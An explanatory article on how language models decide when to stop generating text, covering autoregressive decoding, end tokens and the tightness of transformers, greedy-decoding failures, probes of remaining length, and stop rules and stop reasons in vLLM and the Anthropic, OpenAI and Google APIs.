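# How language models stop generating text, and whether they correct their own errors

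## How a language model writes one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their answers by repeating this prediction. Each time, the software around the model picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. People sometimes describe this as a process that continues until something interrupts it. The details of the procedure determine whether that description is fair and whether such a system can correct its own mistakes.

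Language models write text in pieces called tokens. A token is often a whole word in English but tends to be smaller in other languages. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens or more. The prefix is all the text so far, including both the prompt and the output. In autoregressive generation, which most language models now use, the model predicts one token from the prefix, appends it, and repeats.

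### One step of the loop

Suppose a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the software first puts a system prompt before the question. This is text from the developer, hidden from the user, that here tells the model to answer concisely and correctly. A tokenizer turns the combined text into 29 numbers, one per token. Each number is then converted into an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 values that represents the token. The embeddings pass through the network's layers, and the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with "Charles" among the most likely. The software chooses a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces an end token, which marks the response as finished.

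The model receives the instruction to answer correctly as a few more tokens in the prefix. These tokens shift the probabilities of what follows, perhaps usefully, but no separate part of the model reads the instruction and enforces it.

The network's raw output is a score for each token, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

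Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. So at every step, every token with a finite score, including the end token, has a nonzero probability, even if it would be an absurd continuation.

The probability of a whole output follows from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt $x$ and output tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$,

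$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In one of Jurafsky and Martin's illustrations, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after the prefix "So long and thanks for". Once "all" is added to the prefix, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a finished answer, the last factor is the probability of the end token, so the product includes the chance of stopping at that point. The product measures how likely the text is under the model, not whether the text is true.

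As pseudocode, the loop is short:

```
prefix = tokens of the prompt
output = empty list

repeat:
    scores = network(prefix)            # one score per vocabulary token
    probs  = softmax(scores / temperature)
    token  = choose(probs)              # take the largest, or draw at random
    append token to prefix and to output

    if token is the end token, or a limit is reached:   # <== STOPPING TEST
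        leave the loop

return output
```

The stopping test checks only the token the model just produced and any limits the serving software adds, not whether the output answers the question.

In practice, systems avoid redoing all the work for every new token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) divides the process into two phases. During prefilling, the network processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. During decoding, it adds one token at a time, computing results for that token only and looking up the rest in the cache. Appending a token therefore takes fairly little computation.

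### Choosing the token

The line `choose(probs)` can pick the next token in different ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A made-up model with a vocabulary of four tokens ("four", "five", "no" and the end token) shows the difference.

Suppose the prompt is "two times two is" and the network gives the four tokens scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.09, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to about 24.17. Dividing each exponential by the total gives the probabilities in the first row of this table. The other rows, also invented, show probabilities the same network might produce later.

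| Output so far | "four" | "five" | "no" | end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| four | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| five | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| five no | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| five no four | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Under greedy decoding the output is "four" and then the end token, every time. That sequence has probability 0.83 × 0.90, about 0.75.

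Under sampling, the software picks the next token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.83 gives "four", one between 0.83 and 0.94 gives "five", and so on. Suppose the number is 0.90, which gives "five". The third row now applies, where the end token is by far the most likely next token, with probability 0.70. If the software picks it, the loop stops normally with a wrong answer. The probability of this whole path is 0.11 × 0.70, or about 0.08. But after "five" there is also a 0.25 chance of "no", after which "four" is very likely, so the model will sometimes write "five no four" and then end. The probability of that path is about 0.02.

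Temperature changes the token probabilities before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "five" in the first row falls from 0.11 to about 0.02. At a temperature of 2, it rises to 0.21, and the chance of the end token rises from 0.02 to 0.08, so about one reply in twelve would be empty. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Developers usually also shorten the list of candidate tokens. Xiao and Zhu describe two common methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities and draw a token. With p set to 0.9, only "four" and "five" remain in the first row of the table. Because the end token is removed for that step, the reply can't be empty, but the model can still pick the wrong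 answer.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the most probable text, because a slightly less probable token now may lead to a more probable text overall. Finding the most probable text for certain would mean scoring every possible sequence, and with 10,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10^400 possible sequences of 100 tokens.

The most probable text can also be wrong. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, asked a small open model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, to multiply 473 by 45. Under greedy decoding it answered 21385. It gave the correct answer, 21285, once the prompt included suitable guiding text. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens also raised the chance of a correct answer, with or without the guiding text. Frontier models are far more capable, so the example is weak evidence of how well AI can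 do arithmetic today, but they generate text by the same mechanism. Baptista and colleagues point out that next-token prediction does not rule out a response stating that 2 × 2 = 5. The only protection the method itself offers is that training can make such a response very improbable.

### Why an emitted token stays

Each pass through the loop ends by appending a token. The pseudocode has no line that deletes or replaces a token, and the network outputs only scores for the next position. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) states that "once a token is drawn the model cannot revise it". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation, because an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later step and may spread. How often mistakes spread this way is an empirical question.

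The cache gives engineers a practical reason not to change earlier tokens. The stored results for each token depend on the tokens before it, so replacing the tenth token of a long answer would force the network to recompute the results from that point on. If a chat product displays text as the model produces it, the user may also have already read the original token.

In the ordinary loop, an emitted token is final, although software can discard an output and start over. Beam search, an older decoding method, extends several candidate texts in parallel and drops the weaker ones, but each candidate still grows only at its end. Some experimental generators, such as *Reviser* (2026), can delete and insert text.

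A model can still write that it was wrong, as the toy model did with "five no four", but the correction comes after the wrong token and does not remove it. The network reads the whole prefix at each step, and the prefix now contains the mistake, which it did not when the network was scoring candidates for that position. The network can therefore give a low probability to "yes, five" and a decent one to "no". Training text presumably contains many examples of people saying something and then taking it back, so a retraction is sometimes a likely continuation.

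A language model can retract an error without correcting it. Futurism reported that when users asked ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-5, about a seahorse emoji, it presented a unicorn as the correct one and followed it with "No—hold on". After many more attempts, it gave a "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER", which was the unicorn again. The later tokens neither removed the first answer nor led to a better one.

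### Base, chat and reasoning models

The loop is the same for all the models that this subject involves. What differs is the training, and so the probabilities.

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. It continues a prompt but does not necessarily answer it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

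A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions paired with good responses, and usually also on comparisons between better and worse responses. After this training, the model is likely to continue a question with an answer.

A reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning phase, before it gives its answer. Developers typically train it on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, and reward it for getting them right. When the finished model runs, nothing checks its answers this way unless somebody adds a check. The model cannot change the tokens in its reasoning phase once it has written them, just as it cannot change any others, but its answer comes later and can depart from them. It can therefore try an approach and abandon it before committing to a reply.

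### Three questions in one claim

A language model usually stops because it produces the end token itself, as in the question about Darwin. But some responses run on without getting any closer to an end. Arena (2026), a website where people can compare the responses of different models, has a help page on this problem, which it calls infinite generation. The page attributes it to a known bug and advises users to press the stop button. The idea that a model continues until interrupted therefore fits only some cases, and it also conflates three questions that need separate treatment.

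A model can end its own output by generating a token reserved for that purpose. The existence of this token doesn't explain how a model comes to give it a high probability at a sensible moment, or what happens when the model doesn't.

In the ordinary loop, a language model only appends tokens, so it cannot change what it has already written. It can add a correction later, which may serve the reader as well as a revision would. Some generators are not limited to appending.

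The stopping test doesn't make the model check for errors. A check might still come from behavior learned in training, from a second pass over the finished answer, or from something outside the model, like a calculator or a person.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, the toy model stopped without outside help when it wrote "five" and then the end token, but its answer was wrong.

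## How a model signals that its output is finished

The network scores the end token at every step, along with the rest of the vocabulary. Dräger (2026) notes in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* that training usually treats it like any other token, with no special penalty or incentive. A model has to learn when to stop the same way it learns which word follows "thanks for".

### Learning where texts end

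Before training, developers put an end token after each document. At every position, the training procedure applies a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Adjusting the network to lower the total penalty makes the actual next token more likely. This raises the end token's probability where documents end and lowers it elsewhere, because any probability on it there leaves less for the actual next token.

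Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, use the example of a training set with two texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." After "boy", the first text ends and the second continues with a comma. If the network gives the end token probability $p$ and the comma the rest, the penalty at this point is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so the network does best by matching the share of texts that end there.

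The same holds in general. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, derive the end token's probability after a text $x$ as

$$P(\text{end} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{the whole text is } x)}{P(\text{the text begins with } x)}$$

A high ratio means that texts like this one tend to end here, whether or not they are correct. If people who write that two times two is five usually stop there, the end token becomes likely after "five", as it was in the toy model. Correctness can still have an indirect influence. Where writers tend to fix a visible mistake, the end token will be less likely right after it, and later training that rewards right answers can shift the probabilities further.

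Ordinary features of the text often serve as cues for an ending. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) mentions punctuation, summaries and concluding phrases, which often come just before the end of complete answers in training data. Choi and colleagues saw the effect of such cues in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. As GPT-2 processed Wikipedia passages, the end token's probability rose where the passage could have stopped, such as after a period, and fell again when the passage continued.

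Training data also affects output length. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites a finding by Yue and colleagues that models trained on long captions often keep writing after describing everything relevant in the picture.

### End-of-turn tokens and models that never stop

A base model learns where documents end, but a chatbot has to stop at the end of its turn, even though the conversation may continue. Developers therefore format training conversations with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. After enough examples, the model gives the end-of-turn token a high probability once a reply looks complete. Many chat models also have a separate token for the end of a document.

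This can go wrong if the training examples lack the end-of-turn token, or if the training code ignores it. Padding can cause the second problem by accident. Software that processes several texts at once needs them to have the same length, so it fills the shorter ones with a meaningless padding token. In Baptista and colleagues' mathematical description of generation, every position after the end token holds padding with probability one. Training code normally leaves padding out of the penalty. If a developer also uses the end token as padding, the code skips the real end token along with the filler, and the model isn't trained to finish. It may answer the question properly and then answer it again, or invent the user's next message and reply to that.

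A well-trained model can show the same symptoms if the software is set to stop only at the end-of-document token. When the model produces its end-of-turn token, the software appends it and runs the network again. The prefix now looks like a conversation in which a turn has just ended, so the model is likely to write another turn. A developer can fix this by changing the setting, whereas a model that never learned to finish needs more training or a workaround in the software.

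Too many end tokens in the training data can lead a model to fill its output with them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that fills in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with whichever position it is most confident about. In its training data, blocks often finished with a run of end tokens. The model would put an end token in the last position, then one in the position before it, and so on until the block contained nothing else. Its developers blocked the end token during generation by setting its score to minus infinity, and used a separate end-of-turn token to mark the end of the response.

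### The chance of still running

The stopping probability, written $h_t$, is the probability that the model emits the end token at step $t$, if it has not done so before. It depends on what the model has written, so $h_t$ here is an average over all the outputs that are still running at step $t$. To be running after $n$ steps, an output has to avoid the end token at every one of them:

$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

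The mean length, counting the end token, is $S_0 + S_1 + S_2 + \dots$, where $S_0 = 1$. Three simple formulas for $h_t$ lead to very different behavior.

If $h_t$ is always 0.01, then $S_n = 0.99^n$. About 37% of outputs are still running after 100 steps, and fewer than 1% after 500. The mean length is $1/0.01 = 100$ steps.

Now suppose $h_t = 1/(t+1)$, so that the stopping probability starts at one half and falls slowly towards zero. Each factor is $t/(t+1)$, and most of the product cancels:

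$$S_n = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This goes to zero, so every output ends with probability 1. But the mean length is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit. Half of the outputs stop at the first step, but the rare long ones are long enough to make the mean infinite.

If $h_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, the stopping probability falls faster. Each factor is $t(t+2)/(t+1)^2$, and the product simplifies to

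$$S_n = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches one half, so half of all outputs never end, even though the end token has a positive probability at every step.

| $h_t$ | Running after 10 steps | Running after 1,000 steps | Chance of ever ending | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.004% | 1 | 100 |
| 1/(t+1) | 9% | 0.1% | 1 | infinite |
| 1/(t+1)² | 55% | 50.05% | 1/2 | infinite |

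Du and colleagues call a model "tight" if it has no chance of running forever. They show that a model is tight exactly when the sum of its stopping probabilities, $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + \dots$, is infinite, or when some $h_t$ equals 1. A model with $h_t = 1/(t+1)$ is tight because the sum is infinite, while one with $h_t = 1/(t+1)^2$ is not, because the sum is only about 0.64. One of their examples is a small recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory. Its stopping probability is always positive but shrinks exponentially, and only about 70% of its outputs end.

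Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, cannot fail in this way. Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. In outline, the values inside the network stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes. The scores are therefore bounded too, so the end token's probability after the softmax always stays above some fixed positive number. The rest of the argument is the same as for the constant 0.01.

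The proof doesn't establish how high the floor is. The theorem would still hold if the floor were one in a billion, and the mean length could then be as high as a billion tokens. The proof also assumes that the software samples from the full list of probabilities, which many systems don't do.

### Why greedy decoding can run forever

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If the end token has probability 0.01 at every step and some other token always has 0.3, sampling will stop after 100 steps on average, but greedy decoding will never stop because the end token is never the most probable. Top-k and top-p sampling, which choose from only the most probable tokens, can also run forever if the end token is never among them.

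Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that some decoding methods can run forever by constructing a network that always ranks the end token last but gives it at least a fixed minimum probability. Ordinary sampling from this network ends with probability 1, but any method that drops even the single least likely token at each step runs forever because it always drops the end token.

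Trained networks might behave differently from one built to make a point, so the researchers also trained small recurrent networks on Wikipedia sentences. They gave the networks the first ten tokens of a sentence and counted a continuation as unfinished if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. Greedy decoding left about 12% of continuations unfinished for one type of network and about 1.5% for another, while ordinary sampling left none. The 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, after further training on Wikipedia, did much worse under greedy decoding, with 37.91% of its continuations still unfinished at 500 tokens. Some of these might have ended later, but few of the real passages were anywhere near that long. Many unfinished outputs repeated the same phrase, a problem that has its own causes.

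Welleck and colleagues proposed two remedies. The simpler one changes top-k and top-p sampling so that the end token is always among the candidates. The other is a "self-terminating" model, which computes the end token's probability with a formula that only lets it rise as the text gets longer. Once that probability passes one half, the end token is the most likely token, so greedy decoding stops. With the setting they chose for GPT-2, this happens within about 280 tokens. The share of unfinished continuations fell from 37.91% to zero.

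However, the model became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, rose from 20.92 to 27.25, roughly the difference between choosing among 21 equally likely tokens and choosing among 27. The "I am a boy" example suggests why the new formula has this effect. The end token should be fairly likely after "boy" and much less likely if a comma follows, but a self-terminating model can't lower the end token's probability from one step to the next.

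Choi and colleagues removed this restriction. In their version, the end token's probability can move up and down above a floor of $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number the developer picks. The floor climbs towards 1, so greedy decoding must stop eventually. At the best setting for perplexity, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, GPT-2's perplexity was 20.69, against 20.72 for the ordinary model, so this version no longer reduced quality.

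Most of the practical benefit was gone too. The share of continuations still unfinished at 1,000 tokens was 23%, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, and results varied by about ten percentage points between training runs. The benefit was small because, with $\varepsilon$ that small, the formula gives a floor of only about 1% after 1,000 tokens. The floor doesn't reach one half until about 69,000 tokens, and GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. A larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.0005 cut the unfinished share to 7% but raised perplexity to 21.63. Sampling from just the two most likely tokens left no continuations unfinished, even with the ordinary model.

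These experiments are dated, since they tested GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, on continuing encyclopedia articles rather than answering questions. The point about ranking still applies to any model. A token limit also guarantees that the output ends, and it doesn't change the model's predictions.

### When the best-scoring output is empty

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, which turns out to be useful for stopping. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for a translation model's most probable German output for each of 2,169 English sentences. Checking every possible translation is infeasible, but each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Their program could therefore discard any partial translation that was already less probable than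 the best complete one found so far.

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting of only the end token. Greedy decoding and beam search never produced an empty translation. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, beam search scored 30.3 and the exact search scored 2.1.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the first step, and a good translation has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. The good translation has probability $0.8^{40}$, or about 0.00013, so the empty one is more than seven times as probable. Yet sampling would produce the empty one only about once in a thousand attempts, because the remaining probability is spread over very many longer translations. The problem gets worse with length, and in the experiment the empty translation was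 the most probable one for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

Stahlberg and Byrne see this as a serious fault in the model, and a correct model would give an empty translation almost no probability. But the example shows that a small error at the first step is enough to cause this fault. Banning very short outputs did not solve the problem either. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the best-scoring ones were still less than half as long as the source. A larger and better translation model still gave the empty output the highest score for 25.8% of sentences.

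### What the network represents about remaining length

The end token's probability shows when a model is likely to stop, but not how the network computes that probability. The most detailed account so far comes from Dräger's study, which covers only small recurrent models. These models keep all their information about earlier steps in a hidden state, a list of numbers that they update at each step. Dräger trained networks with a hidden state of 128 numbers to read eight symbols and an instruction to repeat them two, three or four times, then write the copies and an end token.

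Two quantities describe the stopping. The end-token margin is the end token's score minus the highest score of any other token:

$$m_t = z_{t,\text{end}} - \max_{v \neq \text{end}} z_{t,v}$$

The network writes symbols while the margin is zero or negative and stops when it becomes positive. The hitting time is the number of steps until that happens. Dräger's networks received no input after reading the instruction, so the hidden state determined the hitting time even while the margin was still negative.

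In the first type of network, the hidden state tracked how much was left to write. A network with two copies left was in nearly the same state whether the instruction had asked for three copies or four. To test whether this state controls stopping, Dräger used a separate set of sequences to fit a formula that turns the state at the start of a copy into the state for one fewer remaining copy. Applying the formula to new sequences made the network stop one copy early, with every symbol correct, in 94.4% of cases. When Dräger fitted the formula to shuffled examples, no output was entirely correct. This is good evidence that the state causes the network to stop when it does.

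Dräger also trained linear state-space models, which update their hidden state by a simpler rule. The state consists of 64 pairs of numbers, and each pair rotates at its own fixed rate. The pairs' effects on the margin cancel out during copying and line up near the end, somewhat like clock hands that meet at a set time. When Dräger rotated each pair by a random angle, the models still copied at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly but stopped at the intended step in fewer than 5% of runs.

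The task was artificial because the instruction told the networks how many copies to make, whereas people rarely tell a chatbot how long its answer should be. Every sequence also had the same length, so the results can't show whether the networks counted copies or counted down the remaining steps.

For transformers, the evidence comes mostly from probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a network's internal values to see whether they can predict something from them. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model with 28 layers. They could predict a response's final length from about the tenth layer onwards at the first token, and from the second layer at the last token. They interpret the early prediction as planning, but they used only 100 prompts, and each one asked for a particular length, so the probe may have detected the request rather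 than a plan. They also did not alter the internal values to see whether the length changed.

A network can apparently hold information about length without using it to decide when to stop. The same researchers also trained models to count the words in a text, and this alone hardly affected how well the models kept to a requested length. A small Qwen model's score on a length test rose from 46.0 to 46.8, and a small Llama model's fell from 40.9 to 40.7.

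*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports probes that estimate the number of tokens remaining in responses from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The estimates were rough. On ordinary-language datasets, their error was 57% to 88% of the error of a simple statistical guess. But shifting the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B in the direction the probe had found lengthened its answers to school mathematics problems, and shifting them the other way shortened the answers. The representation the probe found therefore seems to influence length, at least in this model and on these problems.

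The probe's estimate also rose by more than 70 tokens on average when a model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a retraction. At other tokens, the estimate typically fell by about 0.7. The increase fits what the model would have learned from its training texts, where a writer who says "Wait" usually has more to say. The increase doesn't indicate whether the text that follows will fix the error.

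The length of an answer can be easier to see in a model that doesn't write from left to right. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, refines a whole block of tokens at once over several steps, so it has to fill unused positions at the end with padding. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, while many of the words were still uncertain, the model gave padding a probability of nearly 100% at every position beyond about 55. The finished answer had 50 tokens. When they asked for different numbers of sentences, the early estimate again came close to the final length, though all these tests were variations on one prompt.

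## Stopping rules applied by serving software

In deployed systems, the single stopping test in the generation loop's pseudocode becomes many rules. Serving software receives requests, runs the network and decides after each token whether to continue. vLLM, a widely used example, is open source, so anyone can read its rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their serving code private, but their documentation lists the reasons a response can end.

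### Checks after each token

After each new token, vLLM runs a short series of checks. In simplified form:

```
if the output is shorter than min_tokens:              continue
if the token is the end token and ignore_eos is off:   finish ("stop")
if the token is in stop_token_ids:                     finish ("stop")
if prompt + output fill the context window,
   or the output has reached max_tokens:               finish ("length")
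otherwise:                                             continue
```

The model's developer lists its end tokens in the files that come with the model. vLLM reads this list and stops generating when the model produces any token on it, including a chat model's end-of-turn token if the developer listed it.

The person sending the request can change how the end token works. If they turn on `ignore_eos`, which is off by default, the software appends the end token like any other and continues generating. This is useful for measuring speed on outputs of a fixed length. The `min_tokens` setting prevents the model from producing an end token until the output reaches a given length. The default of 0 has no effect, but a value of 1 would have prevented the toy model's empty replies.

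Developers can also make other tokens end the output by listing their vocabulary numbers in `stop_token_ids`. This rule works like the one for the end token, but by default the list contains only the end tokens, if any, in the model's files.

The `max_tokens` setting limits how many tokens the model can write. Its default in vLLM's sampling settings is 16, barely a sentence, so developers usually have to raise it. The context window is the most text the model can handle at once, including both the prompt and the output. If the window holds 8,000 tokens and the prompt takes up 7,500, the output can't exceed 500, even if `max_tokens` is higher. When the output reaches either limit, the user receives the text written so far, which may end mid-word.

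If the end token is also the last token the length cap allows, vLLM records a normal stop, because it checks for the end token before it checks the cap.

### Stop strings

A stop string is text, chosen by the developer, that ends the output when it appears there. Developers can use one to stop a model that never learned to finish its turn. If such a model tends to invent the user's next message, the developer can use the label that introduces user messages as a stop string.

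Because a string such as "END" may be split across two tokens, vLLM converts each new token to text and searches the text instead of comparing token numbers. By default, it removes the stop string from the output. When streaming, it also holds back the most recent characters, one fewer than the longest stop string contains. With "END", it holds back two, so the user never sees "EN" before vLLM has checked the next letter.

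The search for a stop string ignores meaning and word boundaries. If the stop string is "END" and the model writes "LEGEND", the software stops generation and the user receives "LEG".

### The same answer with two endings

The toy model with a four-token vocabulary shows how a cap affects an answer. Suppose the prompt is again "two times two is", and the random draws will produce "five", "no", "four" and then the end token.

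With the default cap of 16 tokens, "five" doesn't meet any stopping condition. It isn't an end token or a stop token, the context window has room, and the output is only one token long. The software runs the network again and gets "no", then "four", and neither meets a stopping condition. The fourth token is the end token, so generation finishes with the reason "stop". The user receives "five no four", a wrong answer followed by a correction.

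With a cap of 1, the network gives "five" the same probability in the first step as before. But the output has now reached its cap, so generation stops with the reason "length". The user receives "five", which looks like a complete answer, and only the recorded reason indicates that the model might have continued.

A stop string can hide the correction more thoroughly. If the developer had set "no" as a stop string, the user would again receive "five", but the recorded reason for stopping would be "stop", the same as for the complete answer.

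### Optional limits on repetition and reasoning

Models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the output cap, because of the model itself and how its tokens are chosen. vLLM's `repetition_detection` setting, which is off by default, can end such output early. The developer sets the minimum and maximum length of the repeated pattern, in tokens, and how many copies count as a repetition (at least two).

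The check covers only the end of the output. Suppose the pattern can be one to four tokens long, three copies are required, and the output ends in "a b c d a b c d a b c d", where each letter is a token. vLLM first checks whether the last three tokens are the same, and they aren't. It then compares the last three pairs, then the last three groups of three, and neither set matches. The last three groups of four are identical, so vLLM ends the output and reports the reason as "repetition".

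The repetition check requires an exact match. If a model repeats a sentence but numbers each copy, the copies differ and the check may never stop the output. It will also miss any loop whose repeated unit is longer than the maximum pattern size. A legitimate row of zeros, however, can trigger it. Raising the minimum pattern size to four doesn't fully prevent this, because twelve zeros in a row are three copies of "0 0 0 0".

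vLLM's definition of the "repetition" reason includes the word "hallucination", which usually refers to made-up statements. But the check only compares tokens with earlier tokens, so it would stop any sentence on its third copy, whether or not it was true, and would miss a false sentence that appeared once.

Serving software from PaddlePaddle, an open-source AI platform, detects repetition from the model's probabilities instead. By default, it stops an output after more than 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99. This could catch the numbered sentences that vLLM misses, since the next number in a list is easy to predict. It might also interrupt a model correctly copying a long document.

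Another optional setting in vLLM, `thinking_token_budget`, limits the reasoning phase. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* explains that when the reasoning reaches the budget, the software forces the model to produce the text that marks the end of its reasoning. The model then writes its answer. No budget applies by default, so the reasoning can continue until it reaches a general limit, such as the output cap.

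### Stop reasons in commercial services

A developer who uses a commercial model sends requests through an API, an interface for programs. With each successful response from Claude, Anthropic's model, the developer receives a field called the stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values:

| Stop reason | Why the response ended | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
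| `end_turn` | The model finished its turn | Use the response |
| `max_tokens` | The response reached the output cap | Raise the cap or ask for more |
| `stop_sequence` | The model wrote one of the developer's stop strings | Check which one |
| `tool_use` | The model called a tool | Run the tool and return the result |
| `pause_turn` | A series of calls to tools on Anthropic's servers reached its limit | Send the response back to continue |
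| `refusal` | A safety classifier declined the request | Try another model |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The prompt and response filled the context window | Treat the response as cut off |

Errors, such as a server failure or too many requests, are separate from all seven stop reasons, so a developer who checks only for errors won't notice when the cap cuts off an answer. In streaming, the stop reason is empty at first and arrives only near the end, when the user may already have read most of the text.

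A stop reason of `end_turn` doesn't guarantee a good response. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes returns `end_turn` with no content, particularly after a tool has returned a result. This can happen when a developer adds a user message after every tool result, because the model continues the pattern by ending its turn for the user to speak next. Sending the empty response back unchanged doesn't help, but adding a new message such as "Please continue" may.

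When a model calls a tool, its response ends but the task continues. The model writes a structured request, such as one to look up the weather in San Francisco, and the service passes it to the developer's program with the stop reason `tool_use`. The program runs the tool and sends back the result, which becomes part of the prefix for the next response. If the output cap cuts off a tool call, the developer has to resend the original request with a higher cap.

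OpenAI uses different fields. The details of an incomplete response can include one of four reasons: the response reached the output token limit, it reached the message limit, a content filter stopped it, or the user steered it by sending new input while the model was still writing. When the user steers a response, the service stops it at a suitable point and can then start another that takes the new input into account. OpenAI counts both reasoning and visible text towards the output token limit, so a reasoning model can reach the limit before it writes any of its answer.

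The current interface described in Google's *Gemini Interactions API* has broader categories. A response is "completed" when it finishes, "incomplete" when it stops early, such as at the output cap, and "requires_action" when the model has called a tool that the developer must run. An older Google interface is more specific about some endings but less specific about others. According to Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*, its STOP value covers both a natural stopping point and a stop string, so a developer can't tell them apart from this value alone.

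The services also differ in how they continue a response that was cut off. In Anthropic's sample code, the program sends the partial text back with a new message asking the model to continue where it left off. The added message changes the prefix. Google can instead supply a digital ticket, also called a token, that the developer sends back to resume the interrupted generation.

Two of Google Cloud's finish reasons come closer to testing for errors. One applies to a tool call that the software can't parse, and the other to a call that is invalid in context, such as a call to a function the developer never declared. These rules catch some mistakes in form, but a properly written request for the weather in Boston would pass both even if the user had asked about San Francisco.

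### Cancellation and time limits

A user can end a response, regardless of its content, by pressing a stop button or closing the program. vLLM records this as "abort". Products differ in what they let the user keep, but text already streamed to the screen generally stays there. OpenAI offers a cancel command only for responses running in the background, and its example of a cancelled response still contains the text written so far.

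A time limit can also cut a response short. The developer's program, or a server that passes messages between it and the model, usually sets the limit. vLLM has no time limit among its sampling settings, and none of Anthropic's seven stop reasons refers to one. When the time runs out, the program or server stops waiting, even if the model has almost finished. The user typically sees an error, along with any text that has already arrived.

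### Classifiers that end a response

A safety classifier is a program, often a separate AI model, that sorts text into categories such as "allowed" and "harmful". Providers use classifiers to check requests and responses against their policies, and can decline a request before the model writes anything or stop a response partway through.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists four specific policy categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. A fifth covers other breaches of Anthropic's usage policy. None covers factual error, so the classifiers wouldn't stop a response for giving the wrong boiling point of water. They could stop accurate text if it would be harmful, such as working instructions for building malware. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in security or biology can also trigger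 them mistakenly.

When a classifier interrupts a response, the developer receives the stop reason `refusal` and any text the model had already written. Anthropic tells developers to discard this text, whereas an answer that reached its output cap can still be useful. Developers can arrange for a second model to take over. If the response is streamed, the second model continues from the partial text, so a user may read an answer that two models wrote. Otherwise, the service drops the partial text and the second model starts the answer over.

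A model can also refuse in its own words. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these refusals from the classifier's because they arrive as ordinary text, so a program that checks only for the `refusal` stop reason will miss them.

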